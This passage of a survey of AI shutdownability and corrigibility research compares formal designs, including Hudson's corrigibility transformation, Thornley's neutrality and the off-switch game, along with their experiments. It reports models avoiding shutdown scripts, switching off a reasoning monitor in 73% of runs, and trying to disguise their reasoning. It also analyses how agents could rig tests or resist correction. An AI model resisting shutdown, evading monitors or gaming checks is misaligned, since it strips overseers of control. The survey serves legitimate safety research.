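- They might also come to depend on an agent that has worked well for years, only for it to find a way out and switch itself off.

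The last problem is a reason to keep other operators in practice, as with the chemical plant, because the agent chooses when to shut down and might do so at an inconvenient time. Conitzer sees the design as an addition to other safety methods. People would still try to make the secondary objective safe, and the shutdown goal would be a backup in case they failed.

### Falling back on shutdown after a failed check

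Gillen's design in *Detect Goodhart and shut down* (2025) makes shutdown attractive as a backup. It addresses Goodharting, which means satisfying the wording of a goal in a strange way that the designers didn't want. To detect this, the designers hold back part of what they want and use it as a check.

For a coffee-making agent, the stated goal might be that the user has hot coffee on the desk in five minutes. The requirements withheld from the planner could include no loud noises, normal energy use in the building and the same number of people in the house. A sensible plan should meet them anyway. If a plan doesn't, the stated goal probably allows odd plans.

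A capable planner that knew about the check would treat it as an obstacle. Gillen's solution is to build the check into the agent's objective. Let h stand for "the goal is correctly specified":

U = U_N if h is true
U = U_S if h is false

Here U_S rewards immediate shutdown. The agent first works out the plan that a planner pursuing only U_N would produce, then tests it against the withheld requirements. If the plan passes, the agent proceeds with the task. If it fails, the agent shuts down without anyone pressing a button.

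Thornley asked whether the agent would tamper with the test. He took the design to require an agent that believes it can't affect the result, which would make its beliefs either false or inconsistent. Gillen replied that the agent knows it could rig the test but doesn't want to, just as patients don't falsify a medical test whose result they need. Thornley objected that patients want the truth because it helps them get what they want, whereas the agent needs the truth about its plan only if it already wants what people want. He also argued from his Second Theorem that if the agent ranks some plans above others, it can't be neutral between shutdown and all of them, so it will sometimes want a particular result. Gillen answered that the agent may well hope for one result, as patients do, and still have no reason to interfere.

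The disagreement seems to turn on what h means. Suppose the goal has a 90% chance of being correctly specified, the job is worth 0.6 and shutdown is worth 1. The agent's expected scores are:

| What the agent does | If h is a fact that it can't change | If h only means that the plan passed the test |
|---|---|---|
| Tests honestly | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| Rigs the test to pass, then works | 0.54 | 0.60 |
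| Rigs the test to fail, then shuts down | 0.10 | 1.00 |

If h is a fact that the agent can't change, rigging the test destroys useful information without changing h. In that case, Gillen is right that the agent will test honestly, and Thornley's theorems don't apply because no action changes the odds of h. (Taylor's die works in a similar way, since her agent can't affect the roll.) If h is just the result of the test, Thornley is right that the agent will rig it. Gillen concedes that it could be very difficult to give an advanced agent the right kind of belief about h.

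For this reason, Gillen gives shutdown a higher score than the job and calls this an escape valve. If the agent rigs the test, it will rig it to fail and then shut down. If shutdown were worth only 0.2, the agent would get 0.60 by rigging the test to pass and 0.56 by testing honestly, so it would rig the test and carry on with a goal that might be badly wrong.

The high score is less dangerous here than in the button model because the agent can rig its own test instead of having to frighten someone into pressing a button. Its owners lose the work but learn that something is wrong. If the test depended on a person's judgment of the plan, the agent would again have a reason to influence that person.

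The design also needs the imagined planner to be unaware of the test, since a planner that knew about it would produce a plan that passes. The test can also reject good plans. For example, Gillen suggests requiring the agent to boil the water in the kitchen kettle, which would rule out fetching coffee from a café next door. A reader argued that the requirements held back for the test should include only things people actually want, not their guesses about what a good plan looks like.

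## Methods that do not depend on a cheap replacement

A U_S that takes few resources to pursue limits how much an agent sets aside, but people have to choose it in advance and may later want a different objective, such as a corrected version of U_N. Four other methods, which do not rely on such a U_S, aim to stop an agent from resisting correction. They differ in which switches they permit, whether the agent prepares for the switch, and what they assume.

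### A free option to refuse changes

*Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2026) describes an agent that crosses a grid to reach a target. It must cross a tile that may trigger a shutdown request. A button off the direct route disables these requests. If the agent can refuse requests, it goes straight to the target and refuses any it receives. If its designers forbid refusal, it detours to push the button. If they reward it for accepting requests, it keeps returning to the tile to trigger one. Hudson wants an agent that goes straight to the target and shuts down if asked.

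The method changes the agent's goal in three ways:

1. Every action comes with a free choice to accept or refuse any change that people order through approved channels. Since refusing costs nothing, spending anything to block orders by other means is a waste.
2. The agent gets its reward as soon as it chooses an action, and it ignores all later rewards. The reward is the long-run value of U_N that it predicts from that action if it refuses changes.
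3. The agent gets a small bonus, δ, for accepting changes.

If Q_N is the predicted value in the second step, the new goal is:

reward = Q_N, if the agent refuses changes
reward = Q_N + δ, if the agent accepts them

Suppose, for example, that the target is worth 0.9 by the direct route and 0.8 by the detour, and that the tile triggers a shutdown half the time.

| Action | Value under U_N | Reward under the new goal, with δ = 0.01 |
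|---|---|---|
| Direct route, refuse | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Direct route, accept | 0.45 | 0.91 |
| Detour, refuse | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Detour, accept | 0.80 | 0.81 |

The agent now takes the direct route and accepts. It never refuses, but without the option to refuse, the best predicted value would be 0.8 for the detour and 0.45 for the direct route, so the agent would learn to push the button.

The short-sightedness also matters because an agent that cared about later rewards would have an incentive to avoid any change that stopped it from collecting them. Hudson's agent can still follow long plans, because the predicted value accounts for the distant future. It also can't raise its reward by tampering with its own goal, since the reward arrives before the action takes effect.

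Hudson proves that the new agent accepts changes and does exactly as well on U_N as the original agent until a request arrives. The two main conditions are that U_N does not value the agent's having a particular goal for its own sake, and that an action has the same results whatever goal the agent has. No other goal that makes an agent accept changes does better on U_N when people request none.

People can therefore switch this agent to any objective, but it doesn't prepare for the switch because, as under utility indifference, it acts as if its objective will never change. The agent that writes software for heavy machinery would again leave out the stopping routine.

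Hudson penalizes the agent if it builds another agent that resists changes, and makes the penalty larger than anything the agent could gain on U_N. The agent can also refuse changes to its successors without penalty. The penalty assumes a known list of the actions that create agents that resist changes. Hudson suggests starting with any action that trains a neural network on a goal that resists changes, but that would miss the simple program that runs a cooling pump.

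An agent could also still block orders in some ways. The new goal doesn't discourage blocking that takes no effort, so Hudson advises making the approved channels take at least a little effort to disrupt. Hudson also concedes that an agent might prevent a shutdown as a side effect, for example by melting down the shutdown button's wiring to make paperclips. It is also uncomfortable to give an agent a reliable way to refuse every correction when its training may have gone wrong.

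### Hudson's experiments

In the first experiment, a small neural network had to cross two tiles, each of which shut it down with a probability of 0.9. One tile represented an approved channel, whose orders the agent could refuse, and the other an unapproved one. Each tile had a button that disabled it. The intended behaviour was to disable only the unapproved tile and obey the other. Hudson trained 64 agents with each of five methods. These are the results when only the approved tile was active:

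| Training method | Accepted shutdown | Reached the target |
|---|---|---|
| Corrigibility transformation | 92% | 8% |
| Ordinary training | 8% | 89% |
| Small reward for shutting down | 8% | 88% |
| Large reward for shutting down | 9% | 89% |
| No option to refuse | 2% | 70% |

The transformed agents shut down about as often as the tile signaled them to. Removing the option to refuse mostly led agents to resist by pushing the button instead, which they did in 80% of runs. When the approved tile was inactive, all the transformed agents reached the target.

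In the second experiment, agents collected fruit, and picking an unripe fruit under supervision usually triggered an order to collect only ripe fruit from then on. Where fruit was scarce, the transformed agents accepted the change in 95% of tests, compared with 74% for agents that got a large reward for accepting it and 5% for ordinary agents. Where fruit was plentiful, the large reward worked almost as well as the transformation (96% compared with 98%). Agents that couldn't refuse learned to avoid the supervised fruit.

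The third experiment used language models. Hudson gave Kimi-K2.5, GPT-OSS-120B and GLM-5-Turbo 64 programming problems whose tests they could pass only by cheating, and told them to cheat. Another model monitored their reasoning, and the prompt warned that their code wouldn't run if the monitor detected an intention to cheat. In one version, the models could switch off the monitor with a command, and they did so 73% of the time. In another, the prompt told them to act as though they would disable the monitor but not to disable it. The rate fell to 1%, and attempts to disguise their reasoning fell from 17% to 0.1%. (Almost all of those attempts came from Kimi-K2.5.)

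This last result is weak evidence for the method. The prompt explicitly told the models to avoid the behaviour that the test measured, so their compliance may show only that they follow instructions. Hudson did not train any language model on the new goal, and suggests this as a next step. The grid experiments are a better test because the agents had to learn the behaviour from rewards, although their worlds contained only a few ways to avoid an order.

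### Preferences only between runs of equal length

*Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025) proposes training an agent to have no preference about how long it runs. The agent has preferences only between trajectories of the same length, where a trajectory is everything that happens until shutdown. If it can choose between a short run and a long one, it picks a length at random, then does the best it can in a run of that length. Thornley's Second Theorem does not apply to this agent because its preferences are incomplete.

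Thornley proves that, under some further conditions, such an agent never pays to make one length more likely and another less likely. A question from the later training experiments shows how this works. A model is writing a legal brief and can spend time on a script that changes its chances of an early shutdown:

| | Chance of early shutdown | Score if shutdown is early | Score if shutdown is late | Expected score |
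|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave shutdown alone | 65% | 3 | 9 | 5.1 |
| Write the script | 25% | 1 | 7 | 5.5 |

An expected utility maximiser writes the script. The neutral agent compares outcomes separately for each shutdown time. Writing the script would lower the outcome from 3 to 1 for the early shutdown and from 9 to 7 for the late one, so the agent doesn't write it. For the same reason, it wouldn't give up any work to bring its shutdown forward, which removes much of the motive for frightening people into pressing the button.

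As proposed, the method covers shutdown but not switching to another objective. Hudson notes that replacing an agent's goal resembles shutting one agent down and starting another, so designers could perhaps treat a switch as the end of a run. The agent would then have no reason to resist the switch or to prepare for the new objective.

Hudson also objects that the agent would treat a tiny chance of surviving a shutdown order as if it were certain. Suppose people order an agent running a chemical plant to stop within a minute, and there is a one in a million chance that the order fails and the agent runs for another year. The agent can spend the minute making the plant safe or planning next year's production. If its preferences count only chemicals produced, the two choices score equally if it stops after a minute, but planning scores higher if it runs for a year. The agent therefore plans,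 however small the chance that it will need the plan.

Designers could avoid this by making the agent prefer, among runs of equal length, those that end with the plant in a safe state. The agent would then have a reason to prepare for shutdown. But a stopping routine might improve short runs and slightly worsen long ones. The rule against giving something up to change a run's length doesn't determine how the agent should weigh these effects, so designers would again need something like q.

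A neutral agent might also build successors that resist shutdown. It wouldn't use extra resources to hide the attempt in order to run for longer, so people may notice it more easily.

### Training agents to be neutral

*Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice* introduced a reward for training this behaviour. An agent faces the same situation many times, and its reward shrinks when it keeps choosing the same run length. Within each length, it still gets more reward for better work, so it gets the most reward by spreading its choices across the lengths and doing its best in each.

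Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, used this reward to train agents that collect coins on a grid, where a button delays shutdown. They also trained four language models on 2,048 questions, most of which offered a better and a worse piece of work at each of two shutdown times. They measured neutrality from 0 for an agent that always picks the same length to 1 for one that picks both equally often. (An agent that picks one length three times out of four scores 0.81.) Usefulness is the share of the best possible score that the agent achieves in a run of the length it chose. These are the results on tasks that the agents had not seen in training:

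| Agent | Neutrality after ordinary training | Neutrality with the new reward | Usefulness after ordinary training | Usefulness with the new reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid agent, PPO training | 0.00 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.74 |
| Grid agent, A2C training | 0.00 | 0.77 | 0.64 | 0.74 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.03 | 0.80 | 1.000 | 0.995 |
| Gemma 4 12B | 0.02 | 0.76 | 1.000 | 0.998 |
| Granite 4.2 8B | 0.06 | 0.65 | 0.999 | 0.990 |
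| gpt-oss-20b | 0.04 | 0.88 | 0.999 | 0.993 |

The more important test measured whether the language models would give something up to influence their shutdown, as in the example of the legal brief. Training had not included questions of this kind. Models trained with the new reward chose to do so less often than models given ordinary fine-tuning, by 5 to 20 percentage points depending on the model. When influencing shutdown brought only a small benefit, the difference was 17 to 27 points.

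These figures replace stronger results from an earlier version of *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, which tested two models with about 8 billion parameters each. It reported neutrality above 0.99 for both, and the share of questions on which a model was more likely to pay than not had fallen from over half to under 1%. An update to the paper on 7 October 2026 disclosed that the order of the options had partly caused some of these results. The researchers repeated the experiments with mostly larger models, a random order of options, and time to reason before answering.

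The corrected results still support the method, but a drop of 5 points does not come close to showing that the models would never give something up to influence a shutdown. The models also only answered questions about imaginary shutdowns and did not have to act to influence a real one.

Thorstad objects that neutrality makes agents less useful in the ordinary sense. In his example, pressing a button extends a run from two steps to five and lets the agent collect a second coin. An ordinary agent presses it, while a neutral agent presses it only half the time. The usefulness measure misses this loss because it compares an agent only with others that ran for the same time. In one training question, the best work scores 5 in a short run and 9 in a long one. A neutral model that picks each length equally often averages 7 and still gets the maximum usefulness score.

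Cullen and colleagues accept that the expected score would fit the ordinary meaning better, but an agent that maximised it would have to prefer longer runs, which is the preference they want to remove. Thorstad can make the loss arbitrarily large by having the longer run offer enough coins. The loss matters less if people decide how long an agent runs, because they can choose the longer run themselves.

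### Uncertainty about what people want

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models an agent whose objective is to do what is best for a person, but which doesn't know exactly what that is. The agent can act directly, switch itself off, or propose an action and wait for the person's decision. Nayebi later adapted this game.

Suppose the action is worth 10 to the person if it is good and −6 if it is bad, and switching off is worth 0. The agent thinks both cases are equally likely, so acting directly has an expected value of 2. If the agent instead waits for the person to decide, and the person knows which case it is and stops only the bad action, the expected value is 0.5 × 10 = 5. The agent therefore has a reason to keep its off switch working. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that waiting is never worse than the alternatives when the person decides rationally,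 and is strictly better if the agent thinks the action could be either good or bad.

The incentive weakens as the agent becomes more confident. In the same example, here is what happens if the person makes the wrong decision one time in ten:

| Agent's confidence that the action is good | Act directly | Wait for a person who never errs | Wait for a person who errs 10% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
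| 50% | 2.0 | 5.0 | 4.2 |
| 80% | 6.8 | 8.0 | 7.1 |
| 90% | 8.4 | 9.0 | 8.0 |
| 99% | 9.8 | 9.9 | 8.9 |

Once its confidence exceeds about 84%, the agent stops deferring to the person who sometimes errs. If it were certain of the action's value, it would defer only to someone who always decided correctly. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool. The car has little doubt about what it should do, and the toddler is a poor judge of when to switch it off, so showing the toddler an off switch would be irresponsible.

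Designers could keep the agent deferential by making it less certain than its evidence justifies, but the agent would then be worse at choosing what to propose. In the paper's simulations, this problem was worse when the agent had more actions to choose from. In the model, the person's decision is also the agent's only source of information about what is best. If the agent had other sources, it might disable the switch, learn from them and then decide for itself.

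Thorstad uses this approach to answer Thornley's First Theorem. A request to shut down is evidence that someone expects harm if the agent continues, and an agent that cares about people should take that seriously. He discusses an experiment in which Schlatter and colleagues told thirteen models, partway through a list of maths problems, that asking for another problem would run a shutdown script. The three most capable models avoided shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs. Google DeepMind's interpretability team later tested three leading models and found that the resistance disappeared when the instructions explained how to shut down, or said that a more capable system would replace them. This fits the idea that a request carries information, although the models may just have found the new instructions clearer.

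The weakness is that the agent must already be trying to do what is best for people. Hudson calls giving an agent that aim a difficult open problem and points out that the corrigibility transformation works for other goals too. If the agent has the right objective, people never need to replace it, since new instructions change only what the agent believes they want. The agent would also prepare for a change of instructions whenever it expected the preparation to help people. However, people couldn't direct it to do something it was confident they would regret.

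### Five objectives in strict order

Nayebi keeps the game's three choices but makes the agent defer even if it is confident and the person makes mistakes. He also cites a result by Garber and colleagues that giving the person more information, or the agent less, can weaken the ordinary agent's incentive to wait. His agent has five objectives, from most to least important:

1. Propose actions and wait for the person.
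2. Leave the off switch as likely to work as before.
3. Say only true things.
4. Avoid effects that change what it could later achieve on a range of other objectives.
5. Do the job.

The agent adds up its scores on all five objectives, but the weights are far enough apart that a lower objective can't outweigh the ones above it. Suppose the job's score ranges from −1 to 1, and any side effect that counts lowers the fourth score by at least 0.1. Weights of 34, 23, 22, 21 and 1 then satisfy Nayebi's conditions. Acting without waiting changes the first score from 1 to −1, which lowers the total by 68 points. The agent could gain at most 67 points from the other objectives by doing so (44 on truthfulness, 21 on side effects and 2 on the job), so it waits.

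Nayebi proves that an agent of this kind meets four of Soares and colleagues' five requirements in a one-round game. The remaining requirement concerns successors, which such a game leaves out, and another theorem covers agents that act over many steps and create copies of themselves. He also proves that maximising a single ordinary reward can't meet all five requirements in every environment where the agent can switch itself off, can set its own rewards very high, and gets positive rewards in states people consider catastrophic.

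Real agents would have to learn the five objectives and would make mistakes. For a single round, Nayebi shows that the chance of failure is at most C × ε, where ε measures the errors in learning and planning and C depends on the gaps between the weights. With the weights above, C is about 11, so if ε is 0.01, the chance of failure is at most 11%. Wider gaps, with weights of 400, 202, 201, 200 and 1, lower this limit to about 0.07% for the same ε. But the larger weights also make mistakes in the top four objectives add more to ε.

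The theorems rely on several assumptions. The value of the job must have a known limit. If that limit were 100 instead of 1, the fourth weight would have to exceed 2,000 instead of 20. The agent must also learn all five objectives accurately enough for every situation it meets, which Nayebi regards as an ordinary machine-learning problem of gathering the right data. That seems optimistic for truthfulness and side effects in unfamiliar situations. The person must also approve each action, which would be impractical in a plant that makes thousands of adjustments an hour.

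The method lets people stop the agent but doesn't provide for moving it to another job. It also does less to prepare the agent for shutdown than the second objective suggests. Read literally, that objective penalises any increase or decrease in the chance that the shutdown switch works. An agent that repaired a faulty switch, raising its reliability from 50% to 90%, would receive the same penalty as one that lowered it to 10%. The fourth objective has the same problem, so an agent that could easily add a better stopping routine might be penalised for doing so. Penalising only decreases would fix this, but someone would have to check that the proofs still hold.

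### Steering an agent to one policy or to any

Alexander Turner has argued that few utility maximisers can be steered to arbitrary policies, where a policy is a rule for what to do in each situation. An invented example shows why steering an agent to one fixed policy, such as shutdown, is a weaker requirement.

Suppose people can direct an agent towards any of ten outcomes, one of which is shutdown. The agent assigns each outcome a utility between 0 and 1. It can refuse a direction and bring about its favourite outcome instead, but refusing lowers its utility by 0.1. It therefore accepts a direction only if the outcome's utility is within 0.1 of its favourite's. If its utilities are random, there is a 1 in 5 chance that it would accept shutdown. It would accept all ten outcomes only if all their utilities were within 0.1 of each other, and the chance of this is about 1 in 110 million.

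People who want only shutdown need to get one comparison right, while people who want to choose freely among ten replacements need to get all ten right. An agent that ranks shutdown highest in every situation would switch itself off at once, so a useful agent has to rank it highest only after an order. This conditional ranking also has to be right for just one replacement in the first case and for all ten in the second. This reason to settle on U_S in advance doesn't depend on how many resources U_S takes to pursue. Staple-making would work as well as shutdown if people were sure they would never want anything else.

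Hudson's agent accepts any objective because its reward depends on what it chooses, not on the outcome. Hudson also proves that an agent with enough actions to choose from can be willing to let people interrupt any action partway through only if its rewards work this way.

Counting utility functions doesn't show which ones training will produce. Thorstad makes this point about a similar argument by Krakovna and Kramar, who assume that an agent is equally likely to learn any reward function that fits its training. For every such function that favours shutdown in a new situation, they construct another that favours staying on, by swapping the reward for being shut down with the reward for a state the agent can keep returning to. Thorstad replies that training in some situations affects behaviour in similar ones, so a model that has learned not to steal garden snakes is unlikely to steal an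 albino snake. He seems right about the probabilities, but the count still shows how much more designers have to specify when they want an agent to accept every possible replacement.

The table compares the four methods with lackofcheese's formula, in which the agent gives weight to both objectives and U_S takes few resources to pursue.

| Method | Can people switch the agent to any objective? | Does the agent prepare? | Main assumptions |
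|---|---|---|---|
| Corrigibility transformation | Yes, through approved channels | No | The agent ignores later rewards, can refuse at no cost, and gets the same results from an action whatever its goal |
| Preferences between runs of equal length | No, only shutdown | Only if its preferences reward a safe stop | Neutrality learned in training carries over to real situations |
| Off-switch game | There is only one objective, but people can change what the agent believes they want | Yes, if it expects this to help them | The agent already wants what is best for people, remains uncertain, and trusts their decisions |
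| Five ranked objectives | No, only shutdown | It leaves the switch as it is | The job's value has a known limit, and the agent learns all five objectives accurately |
| Weight on both objectives, with a cheap U_S | No, only the U_S chosen in advance | Yes, with a small reserve | People can specify U_S, and pressing the button doesn't itself change what the agent can achieve |
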